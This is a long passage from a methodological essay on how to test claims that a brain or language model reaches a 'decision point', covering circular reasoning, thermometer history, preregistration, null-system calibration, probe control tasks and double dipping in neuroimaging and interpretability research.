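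Steele and Werndl report Worrall's reply that in such cases only some of the data fix the free parameter, and the rest support the theory. On this view, in the example of the eight readings, the first A locates the switch and the absence of any later B supports the step. Steele and Werndl object that splitting the data this way can waste information. The disagreement makes little practical difference here, because either way the support comes from a pattern that the graded hypothesis makes less likely.

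In some cases the two views agree exactly. *Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) compares two formulas that each have three unknown constants and no error term. Three data points determine the constants of both formulas but favour neither, because the example treats all versions of the formulas as equally likely at the start. A fourth point then fits one formula and refutes the other.

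In the Bayesian argument, the same evidence can also be counted only once. A detective who suspects a rich guest because of an earring and some hair at the crime scene can't cite them again to become more certain. If a dataset gives a ratio of 16, analysing it again does not raise the ratio to 16 × 16 = 256. Double dipping is much the same mistake, because the noise that led to a result being selected is counted as further support for it.

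Hitchcock and Sober suggest that fitting a theory to known data is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching the noise as well as the signal. A model that can add a new decision point for every wobble in a recording will fit that recording closely but predict the next one badly. Researchers can guard against this by penalising extra parameters or testing the model on data they kept aside. These methods reduce overfitting, but they don't remove definitional circularity, as the example of the S-shaped curve showed.

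Mayo and some of her critics still disagree about whether a procedure's behaviour on other possible data matters at all. The critics she discusses in a 2025 paper appeal to the Likelihood Principle, on which the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually observed. Following it requires the probability of the complete recording under each hypothesis, which is hard to calculate for a brain or a large language model. But if a reader knows only that a procedure reported a decision point, the report is the data, and its probability under each hypothesis depends on how often the procedure reports a decision point when that hypothesis is true. Mayo and these critics therefore need the same error rates in this case.

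### How the first thermometers became trustworthy

A measure can become trustworthy even if its justification was circular at first. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) examines how scientists achieved this with thermometers. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so people infer it from something else, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law that connects height to temperature, but checking that law requires already knowing the temperatures, which seems to require a working thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

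NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* compare thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 and 100 at the ends of the scale, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. Their agreement at 0 and 100 was no evidence of accuracy because the makers had set those marks to agree, so only the readings in between could reveal a problem.

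Scientists used the freezing and boiling of water as fixed points for thermometers, although they had to check that each happened at a constant temperature. They could then compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature, assuming only that a body has one temperature at a time. In the 1840s, the French scientist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely. This counted against mercury as a standard. The air thermometers had passed a test they could have failed, though this did not prove that they were accurate.

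The potter Josiah Wedgwood used the shrinkage of clay pieces to measure heat in furnaces too hot for mercury thermometers. His critics preferred other methods. According to the NYU notes, Chang judges that each of these other methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Such agreement is impressive if the methods rely on different assumptions, but a shared assumption may explain it.

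Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. Each standard only has to be good enough to help build the next one, which can then correct it. People first judged heat by touch and trusted early thermometers partly because they roughly matched those judgements. Later they trusted thermometers over touch, for instance when lukewarm water felt hot to a cold hand.

A measure of decision points would need to be checked on cases where the time of the decision is known or limited by something other than the measure. If a barrier blocks the target that a monkey was preparing to reach, the replacement decision cannot come before the barrier moves. In an artificial network, an engineer could build in a commitment at a known step. A measure that gave the wrong time in these cases would need correcting. One that gave the right time only after its designers had tuned it on the same cases would still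 need testing on others.

A decision point would also have to be repeatable, so two decoders that use different neurons should give similar times on the same trial. Comparing averages over trials is too lenient, because even times spread at random can have a very stable average. Agreement on single trials isn't enough either. If the tally follows a random walk, two perfect recordings of it would always give the same last switch, even though that switch is a real event and not a decision.

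The neural measure would therefore have to agree with another measure that relies on different assumptions. If the neural estimate marks a commitment, clicks should stop influencing the animal's choice at that time, whether it comes early or late in the trial. Luo and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind. Iteration would begin if researchers used mismatches between the two measures to improve the neural one, and the improved version then did better on new animals and tasks.

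It may not be possible to standardise the meaning of "decision point". *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* contrasts temperature, whose meaning scientists could standardise, with quality of life, whose meaning they cannot. Luchetti, in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, warns that circularity can threaten a psychological measure when there is no independent way to check whether it measures its target. "The point after which new evidence no longer changes the choice" is precise enough to resemble temperature. "The moment of making up one's mind" may be more like quality of life. If careful measures of the first continued to disagree, the best explanation might be that the choice has no single decision point.

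### A working rule

These arguments suggest that researchers should first list everything that went into the locating procedure, including the labels, the outcomes, the class of model, the exclusions and the final formula. They should then test a consequence of the claimed decision point that nothing on the list guarantees.

| What entered the procedure | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
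|---|---|---|
| Labels: the decoder learned from left and right choices | An output that separates the choices, if the activity carries that information | Whether the preference jumps or shifts by degrees on single trials |
| Outcomes: the final choice identifies the last switch | No change of side after the reported time | Whether different evidence after that time would have changed the choice |
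| Model class: every version of the model has a bound | An account of the data in terms of commitment | Whether a model without a bound predicts the behaviour equally well |
| Exclusions: the researcher dropped trials without a clear preference | Remaining trials that look decisive | Whether the claim holds for the dropped trials |
| Formula: the point is the largest rise | One point on every trial | Whether the rise is larger than a graded process would produce |

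Applying the rule means asking whether a graded process, put through the same procedure, would pass the proposed test about as often as a system with a decision point. If it would, the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the test is not independent of the assumption.

The idealised rat without a bound shows how a better test works. The last-switch rule guarantees that the rat's tally stays on one side after the reported time, but not that later clicks are irrelevant, as they would be after a real decision. Testing whether later clicks matter would show that the rat had not decided by the reported time, because clicks after its last switch could still change its choice.

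This test makes its own assumptions, including that the rat has time to hear and use the later clicks. Clicks just before the movement may arrive too late to affect the turn, even in a rat that never commits. If the claimed decision point comes that late, a graded process would also pass the test. The researcher must therefore measure separately how long a click takes to affect the turn, or choose trials on which the claimed point comes early enough for later clicks to matter.

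## Setting the criteria in advance and checking their error rate

Researchers who reconstruct their procedure after seeing the results may leave out steps, or remember a choice as obvious even though the data suggested it. It is safer to write down the whole procedure first, along with the results that would count against the claim. The researcher can then run the written procedure on null systems, which have no decision point, and count how often it reports one.

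### A criteria sheet for an invented experiment

Suppose a monkey watches drifting dots for one second, then looks left or right to report which way most of them moved. A decoder trained on other trials estimates the monkey's preference every 50 milliseconds, from the start of the dots to the end, with positive values for right and negative values for left. Each of the 400 trials therefore has 21 readings and 20 changes between them. The researcher suspects that the monkey settles on an answer in a sudden jump.

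| Item | Entry for this experiment |
|---|---|
| What counts as categorical | On a single trial, the preference jumps to one side between two readings, and dots shown afterwards do not alter the choice |
| Locating formula | Find the largest change in either direction; report the midpoint between its two readings, or "none" if the change fails the sharpness rule |
| Search window | The full second of dots and nothing after it |
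| Threshold | At least 30% of trials must return a point |
| Minimum sharpness | The largest change must be at least three times the next largest |
| Exclusions | Trials on which the monkey looks away before the dots end; sessions in which the decoder predicts fewer than 75% of choices on other trials |
| Rival accounts | A running tally without a bound; a tally with occasional large steps; a smooth rise that starts at a different time on each trial |

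Unlike the last-switch rule, the formula does not use the monkey's final choice. The exclusions depend only on eye position and on the decoder's accuracy elsewhere, so they don't remove individual trials for looking hesitant.

The sheet also needs a verdict for each result the researcher might get.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of trials return a point, and extra dots after it have no effect on the choice | Supports the claim |
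| At least 30% of trials return a point, but extra dots after it still change the choice | Supports sudden jumps, but refutes the claim that they settle the outcome |
| Between 15% and 30% of trials return a point | Weakens the claim that the monkey usually decides in this way |
| Fewer than 15% do, although the procedure finds artificial jumps added to the same recordings | Refutes the claim for jumps of that size |
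| Fewer than 15% do, and the procedure misses the artificial jumps too | No verdict |
| Two decoders that use different neurons give times more than 100 milliseconds apart on most trials | Refutes the claimed times, whatever the share of trials |

Without the "no verdict" row, a poor recording would count as evidence for a graded process.

### Why honest researchers need one too

Honest researchers also need a sheet like this. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that flexible analysis misleads them too. They write a test on data y as T(y; φ), where φ stands for all the choices in the analysis, such as which cases to exclude. A researcher can fix φ beforehand, or try many versions and report the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead run a single test but would have run a different one on different data, so φ depends on y. When critics raise the problem,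 these researchers think they are being accused of trying every version, and they truthfully reply that they ran one test.

In the dots experiment, a researcher without a sheet of preset criteria might notice that the clearest jumps come after 300 milliseconds. Starting the search there would seem obviously right, since the monkey has to see some dots before it can judge them. If the clearest jumps had come at 150 milliseconds, the same researcher might have kept the early part, since trained monkeys are quick. Either decision would be defensible and wouldn't feel like a choice. But an error rate covers all the data the experiment might have produced, including data that would have led to the other window. Suppose twelve defensible versions of the analysis each have a 5% chance of supporting the claim on a null system. The chance that at least one of them does so is 5% if they always agree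 and 46% if they are independent. A researcher who lets the data suggest the version runs a risk somewhere between those figures.

Gelman and Loken's examples come from psychology. Two studies in the same journal in the same year looked for effects of the menstrual cycle, one on the colour of women's clothes and the other on their politics. Both found significant results, but they used different rules to divide the cycle. The clothing study compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The politics study compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest.

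They also describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl checked their own finding of a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Before publishing, the team collected a large new sample and analysed it according to a plan they had already settled. The second study had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance if the original estimate was right, but its p-value was 0.59.

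### Seventy teams and one set of scans

This flexibility matters to the extent that defensible analyses disagree. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 research teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had performed a task about decisions under risk. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Each team had up to 100 days to test the same nine hypotheses with its usual methods and answer yes or no to each. Each hypothesis was about activity in a particular brain region.

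No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and for each of three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, the figure ranged from 21.4% to 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (50% would be an even split). For every hypothesis, at least four teams' analyses gave a significant result, so anyone who wanted a positive finding could have copied a method that a research group had used in good faith.

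Researchers in the field overestimated how many teams would report significant results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran markets in which people traded on this share for each hypothesis. The average forecast was 60% among team members and 69% among outsiders, but the actual average was below a third.

All 70 teams had their hypotheses in advance, so stating a hypothesis beforehand is not enough. A hypothesis such as "The monkey settles on an answer in a sudden jump" fills in only one line of the criteria sheet. Even a complete sheet commits only one team to one analysis, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues accept that preregistration (recording the plan before the study begins) would not make different teams agree. They recommend running several analyses on the same data and validating each on simulated data. For decision points, the sheet could name two or three locating formulas and treat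 any disagreement between them as a result.

### Does committing in advance change what researchers find?

The strictest form of preregistration is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The Center for Open Science says a journal may later withdraw its acceptance only for poor quality assurance, failure to follow the plan, or serious reporting problems that the authors can't resolve. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

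Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports in psychology that they could find up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 52-point gap did not come from an experiment. Researchers chose their own format, and they may prefer Registered Reports for risky ideas or for repeating findings they doubt, which would lower the share of positive results without reducing bias. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons, which included ordinary preregistered studies as well as Registered Reports. In one, 64% of preregistered studies had positive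 results, compared with 79% of the rest. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%.

Ordinary preregistration may have a smaller effect partly because researchers do not always follow their plans. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (Munafò, Nosek and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of clinical trials in which only 13% reported outcomes that fully matched their preregistration. In a set of psychology experiments with public plans, about 70% of published reports omitted at least one measured outcome. A criteria sheet is therefore useful only if readers can compare it with the paper.

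Researchers who follow a fixed plan may still explore, as long as they label the results as exploration. Registered Reports explicitly allow extra analyses after the data are in. A common objection is that a fixed plan nevertheless stifles exploration, and Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with it. They say that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance, and that preregistration means little for election data that everyone has already studied. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two formats about equally for novelty and creativity, and the Registered Reports much higher for rigour. This counts against the idea that Registered Reports are dull, but it doesn't show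 what the same scientists would have discovered without a plan.

The objection is stronger where data are scarce. Someone who studies a language model can explore on one set of problems, write the sheet, and run the model on new problems the next day. But a researcher with recordings from two monkeys may have no new data to test on, and may have to describe the result as exploratory.

Preregistering a rule for locating decision points doesn't make the rule valid. A researcher could preregister the last-switch rule, follow it exactly and still report a decision point on every trial of a random walk. Preregistration would stop the researcher from choosing a rule to suit the data, but the last-switch rule yields a decision point whatever the data. To discover this, the researcher has to try the rule on systems that make no decision.

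### Tuning the rule on null systems

The sheet requires the largest change to be at least three times the next largest. To see how often a system without a decision would pass, take a tally without a bound that makes 20 independent changes per trial, each as likely to favour left as right. Suppose their sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small changes are common and larger ones steadily rarer. With n changes, the chance that the largest is at least k times the next largest, for any whole number k above 1, is

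k! / [(n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + k − 1)].

This formula relies on the fact that, in exponential samples, the difference between the two largest values doesn't depend on the size of the smaller one. For 20 changes and a ratio of three, the chance is 6/(21 × 22), or 1.3%, so the procedure would report a decision point on about one trial in 77.

A tally with occasional large steps is harder to rule out. Suppose that, above some minimum size, each doubling of the size threshold leaves a quarter as many steps. The chance of a false alarm is then 1/k² for a ratio of k, or 11% for a ratio of three, regardless of the number of changes. This tally makes sudden jumps, but none of them settles the outcome, since a later step may be just as large in the other direction.

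We can measure how often the rule misses a real jump by replacing one of the 20 exponentially distributed changes with a jump ten times their average size. The rule finds the jump if each of the other 19 changes is at most 1/k of its size, which has probability (1 − e^(−10/k))¹⁹.

| Required ratio | False alarms, exponential steps | False alarms, occasional large steps | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|---|
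| 2 | 9.5% | 25% | 88% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 11% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6% | 20% |

A stricter rule makes a reported point more convincing but a "none" less informative. Against the exponential tally, raising the required ratio from three to four increases the likelihood ratio of a reported point from about 39 to about 87. It also raises the likelihood ratio of a "none" from 0.51 to 0.81, so a "none" then hardly counts against the claim.

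The sheet's 30% threshold lies between the rates expected from two kinds of system. The worst rival calculated so far gives a point on 11% of trials. A monkey that made a jump of this size on every trial would give one on about 50%, because the rule misses half of such jumps on single trials. Over 400 independent trials, chance alone would almost never put either system on the wrong side of the threshold.

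The rule is unlikely to mistake a smooth rise, the last alternative on the sheet, for a jump. If the preference climbs along an S-shaped curve over several hundred milliseconds, the changes on either side of the steepest one are nearly as large, so the rule returns "none". A smooth rise that took less than about 80 milliseconds could pass for a jump, depending on when the readings fell.

The calculations assume that the researcher can observe the tally directly. A full calibration would simulate neurons whose noisy firing depends on the tally, train a decoder on them, apply the exclusions and then use the formula, because each of these steps could create a jump or blur one. Realistic noise levels can come from pilot recordings not used in the final test. The researcher also has to repeat the calibration after any change to the sheet. For example, shortening the search window to 500 milliseconds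 leaves 10 changes instead of 20 and raises the false-alarm rate on the exponential tally from 1.3% to 4.5%. Making such changes after seeing the real data would reintroduce the problem of forking paths.

### What different null systems rule out

Researchers use several kinds of null system, and a claim that survives one of them may fail another.

| Null system | What a better result on the real system rules out | What remains possible |
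|---|---|---|
| Shuffled choices | The decoder found only chance patterns | A graded process that predicts the choice |
| Choices shuffled among states at the same position | The decoder only read how far along the trial or text the state was | A graded process that predicts the choice |
| Control task | The decoder could have learned arbitrary labels just as well | Information that the system carries but doesn't use |
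| Randomised network | The input, passed through untrained layers, was enough | Any process acquired in training, graded or categorical |
| Simulated graded process | That particular graded process | Graded processes that nobody simulated |

Only the simulated graded process tests whether the preference jumped or drifted, while the other nulls test whether the decoder's output means anything.

The effect of position in the text is easy to overlook. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a patch would succeed (a patch copies activations from one run of a model into another). Patches from early in a chain of thought succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe could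 learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their counterparts trained on these shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A probe for commitment could also score well by recognising position if models usually commit late in the text.

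In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a powerful probe might learn a task with little help from the network's representation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains their remedy, which is to give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and label every occurrence of the word accordingly, so that "walk" might be an adjective throughout. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

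This control would expose a weakness in some searches for decision points. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict a language model's final answer from the third sentence of its reasoning, then tests it on new runs of the same questions. The probe may have learned to match each question to the model's usual answer. If it can also learn an answer assigned at random to each question, its accuracy at the third sentence is weak evidence of when the model decided.

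*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but the measure has critics. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one label everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored 74% on the random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion, so it questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A control task is a useful warning about memorisation, but its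 score does not measure only what the network encodes.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some of them appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of AI systems has a similar problem.

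Its demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers, so the network has learned nothing. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. It then tested whether the main directions of variation in these averages were correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant without correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't trained on.

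A standard correction would remove the weak correlations, as the paper points out. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, so a further experiment compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. The p-value was

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of copies).

Twenty randomised copies can be enough, because the smallest possible p-value is then 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the randomised copies. When the probe was tested on parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The input already contains much of this information and random layers don't destroy it, so a probe can find information in a trained network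 that was already present in the input words.

The same could happen with a decision. If the wording of a question hints at the answer a model tends to give, a probe may predict that answer from the first layer. Running the probe on a network with randomised layers would show how much of its success came from the wording.

*The Dead Salmons* sorts the problems of interpretability research into four failure modes, and claims about decision points can suffer from all of them:

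- Estimation error covers results that change with the sample or settings, and missing corrections for multiple tests. A search through thousands of combinations of neurons and moments invites it.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher fits a single step to a preference that goes back and forth.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. If two pathways carry the same signal and either is enough to produce the output, the evidence may fit "the choice happens here" equally well for both.
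- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher measures the earliest time at which a choice is decodable and reports it as the time of the decision.

Comparison with a randomised network helps with the mismatch, but the paper calls it "a low bar" and treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. The bar may be especially low for decision points, because a language model with random weights can't reason towards an answer. Almost any sign of progress in a trained model will exceed it, even if that model reached its answer gradually. A more demanding null is a system that performs the task well without ever making a categorical decision, such as the rat that keeps a running tally.

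### Systems that do contain a decision

A procedure that never reports a decision point would have no false alarms, so the researcher also has to measure misses. This means running the procedure being tested on systems that decide at a known time, and recording the share of decisions it finds and the error in the times it reports.

Some misses result from the timing of the readings. Suppose that a jump takes 30 milliseconds at constant speed and that all other changes are negligible. If a reading falls in the middle half of the jump, it splits the jump into two changes, neither of which is three times the other. With readings every 50 milliseconds, the rule would therefore miss 30% of these jumps. Taking a second set of readings offset by 25 milliseconds would help, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm.

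More fundamentally, the rule misses the categorical decision made by the idealised rat with a bound at five clicks. The click that takes the rat's tally to the bound moves it by one, like every earlier click, so the largest change is no larger than the next largest and the rule returns "none" on every trial. A low share of reported points could therefore refute the claim that the monkey decides in a jump, but would leave open whether it commits without one. The researcher would have to either keep the claim that narrow, or add a formula that detects when a tally stops responding to new evidence and test the new version on all the null systems before opening the real recordings.

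## Searching in one set of data and testing in another

Null systems show how often a procedure goes wrong on simulated data. With real recordings, the researcher also has to avoid double dipping, which means selecting and testing a result on the same data. Splitting the data prevents this only if the test part does not influence the search, and such influence is easy to miss.

### Strong results from random numbers

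Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran ordinary brain-imaging analyses on data that contained no effect. They started from a real fMRI experiment in which people judged whether pictured objects were animate in one task and whether they were pleasant in another. They first used all the scanning runs to select voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a decoder on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The decoder appeared to identify the task with more than 90% accuracy.

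The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. The decoder had not trained on the even runs, but the voxel selection had used them, so it favoured voxels whose noise happened to follow the same pattern in both halves. When the selection excluded the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

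A search can find a real effect and still bias a later test on the same data. In a second simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, with a strict correction for multiple tests, and found the right region. When they then compared A with B in the same data, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection had favoured voxels where noise raised the response to A.

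These errors are easy to miss in published papers. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found double dipping in 57 of the 134 papers, and another 20 gave too little detail for them to judge.

Using the same data twice is sometimes legitimate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues require the test statistic to be independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, which means that, if there is no effect, passing the selection must not make any test result more likely. Suppose a researcher selects neurons by their average rate before left choices plus their average rate before right choices, then tests the difference between the two averages. With equal numbers of left and right trials and equal noise, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. But if the monkey went right on 90 trials and left on 10, the left average is much noisier, and the correlation between the noise in the sum and the noise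 in the difference (right minus left) is

(1/90 − 1/10) / (1/90 + 1/10) = −0.8.

The selection then favours neurons that happened to fire more before left choices, and the test finds a preference for left where none exists.

### The dispute over "puzzlingly high" correlations

In the same year, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, applied a similar criticism to named studies. These studies reported correlations between people's brain activity and their personality or emotions, some above 0.8. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe:

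observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Vul and colleagues estimated reliabilities of about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, even a perfect true correlation would give a measured correlation of only about 0.74 on average. They asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations and got details for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had searched for voxels that correlated with the personality measure across people, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

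Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren’t Voodoo*, replied that searching the whole brain, with a proper correction, is a valid single-step test of where a correlation exists, and that the correlations reported afterwards only described the result. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the criticism overstated and said specialists already knew its main points.

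In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) accepted that a corrected search can show that a correlation exists, but objected to estimating its size from the same data. They gave examples of researchers who had done this. One article, co-written by Lieberman, claimed that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a measure, compared with 16% for a questionnaire. In the only reanalysis they knew of, the correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, and the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%, once the selection and the estimate used different scanning runs.

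Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a small study, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so any that passes is probably an overestimate. Vul and colleagues replied that small samples and double dipping make each other worse.

Nichols and Vul, who had been opponents in the dispute, later co-wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), which calls an analysis circular if it uses data selected for showing the effect of interest or a related one. For decision points, the dispute suggests that a corrected search can establish that some site predicts the choice, but that estimates of accuracy or sharpness at the best site have to come from other data.

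### The best of a thousand sites

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a language model chooses between answers A and B. The researcher trains a probe at each of 1,000 candidate sites (40 layers at each of 25 positions in the text) and scores every probe on 100 trials. If the activations contain no information about the answer, each probe performs at chance, with an average score of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points.

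If the sites are independent, the best one should score about 66% by guessing. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and 50 + 3.24 × 5 = 66.2 (the exact calculation for 100 guesses gives 66.1). A single probe would guess at least 66 answers correctly less than once in 1,000 attempts, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 sites does this well is 59%.

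The best site has no advantage on 100 new trials, so its expected score is 50%. Because the researcher now tests only one site, 59 correct answers are enough for significance at the 5% level. To claim success from the original search, the researcher would need a site with at least 70 correct answers.

Now suppose one site really predicts the answer with 60% accuracy. In the original search it would have the highest score only about one time in ten, because some useless site usually scores higher by luck. A failed test on new data may therefore mean the search picked the wrong site. If the real site reached the threshold of 70%, its score would overstate its accuracy by at least 10 points, which is the effect Yarkoni described. With 1,000 trials per site, the threshold would fall to about 56%, and the real site would almost always pass with a score that was not much too high.

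Neighbouring layers and positions usually carry similar information, so their probes tend to be wrong on the same trials. The search therefore has fewer independent chances of a lucky result. The table assumes that every pair of sites has the same correlation and uses a normal approximation.

| Correlation between any two sites' scores | Expected score of the best site | Chance that it reaches 59% with no signal |
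|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 61% | About 80% |
| 0.9 | 55% | About 24% |
| 1 | 50% | About 4% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, an uncorrected test of the best site would give a false positive about five times too often. Correlation can also make a false positive more convincing, because nearby sites share the chance noise that raised the best site's score. A map of the scores would show a smooth peak, which readers could easily mistake for confirmation from neighbouring layers.

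To find the right threshold without knowing the correlations, the researcher can shuffle the answers among the trials, using the same shuffle at every site, and repeat the whole search. The best scores from many shuffles show how high a score the search can find by luck. This tests whether any site predicts the answer, but fairly estimating how well the chosen site predicts it still requires new trials.

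### Choosing what to hold out

Before searching, the researcher sets aside some of the data for the test. The unit to set aside depends on how widely the claim is supposed to apply.

| Held-out unit | What a successful test supports |
|---|---|
| Trials | The result holds for the same recording or the same prompts |
| Sessions | It survives changes in the electrodes and the animal from day to day |
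| Animals | It holds in animals that played no part in the search |
| Prompts | It doesn't depend on recognising particular questions |
| Templates | It doesn't depend on one way of wording the questions |
| Tasks | It extends to another kind of problem |
| Models | It extends to networks with other weights |

Trials from one session are rarely independent, because an animal's attention and the recording quality change slowly. If neighbouring trials fall on different sides of the split, the two sides share these changes. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend dividing fMRI data by whole scanning runs for a similar reason. Vul and colleagues at first recommended the same, but later conceded that splitting by person may be necessary, because their simulations had left out differences between people.

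Before testing held-out animals or models, the researcher also has to describe the site in terms that apply to them, such as a brain region or a fraction of the network's depth. A particular neuron has no exact counterpart in another monkey, and layer 17 may be in the middle of one language model and near the end of another.

Most locating procedures have settings, such as how strongly to smooth the data. Trying ten settings at each of the 1,000 sites could create 10,000 candidates. If these were independent, the expected best score on pure noise would rise from 66% to 69%.

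Nested cross-validation keeps the test data out of this tuning. With five groups of prompts, the researcher sets one group aside and uses the other four to choose the settings and the site. Those four are split again during this stage, so that each setting is judged on prompts its probe did not train on. The researcher then scores the chosen probe on the fifth group, repeats the process with each group set aside in turn, and averages the five scores.

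Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to be redone from scratch in each round. The chosen site may therefore differ between rounds, and the average score measures how well the whole procedure works rather than any one site. If one round selects layer 12 and another selects layer 31, the procedure may predict the answer well, but this result gives little support to the claim that the model decides in a particular layer.

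To test a specific site, the researcher needs data that was not used in the cross-validation. The researcher fixes the layer, position, probe weights, settings and pass mark, then runs the test once. If the site fails, trying the next best one on the same data turns the test into another search. Five independent attempts at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false success.

### How test data leak into the search

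A split that looks clean can still leak information from the search data into the test data, often because the readings were smoothed first. Suppose a researcher replaces each reading with the average of itself and its two neighbours, then searches the odd-numbered readings and tests on the even-numbered ones. Adjacent averages share two of their three readings, so if the original noise was independent, the noise in adjacent averages has a correlation of 2/3. The researcher should split the data first and smooth each part separately.

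Smoothing can also carry information back in time. If each reading is an average over 100 milliseconds centred on that moment, a jump at 400 milliseconds starts to affect the trace at 350. A filter that uses only past readings avoids this, although it makes the jump appear later than it occurred.

If the same questions appear in both sets of data, a probe can succeed just by identifying the question. If a model gives its usual answer to each question on 90% of runs, and that answer is A for half of the questions and B for the rest, a probe that only identifies the question will score 90% on new runs of the same questions but 50% on new questions. A question with only its names and numbers changed may still be too similar to the original, so the researcher should keep all versions of a template in the same set.

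Normalisation rescales data to make them comparable, for instance by subtracting each neuron's average rate and dividing by its standard deviation. If the researcher calculates the average and standard deviation from all the trials, the test trials affect the search. With hundreds of trials the effect is usually small, but the researcher can easily avoid it by calculating both from the search trials alone and applying them unchanged to the test trials.

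Normalising across time within a trial can do much more damage. Take the random walk that stands for a tally without a bound, and subtract from each trial its average over the whole trial, as a researcher might do to remove slow drift. The tally always starts at zero, so the first reading becomes minus the trial's average. That average depends on the whole walk and has a correlation of √3/2 with its final value. Putting this correlation in place of √t in the earlier accuracy formula gives

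1/2 + (1/π)·arcsin(√3/2) = 5/6.

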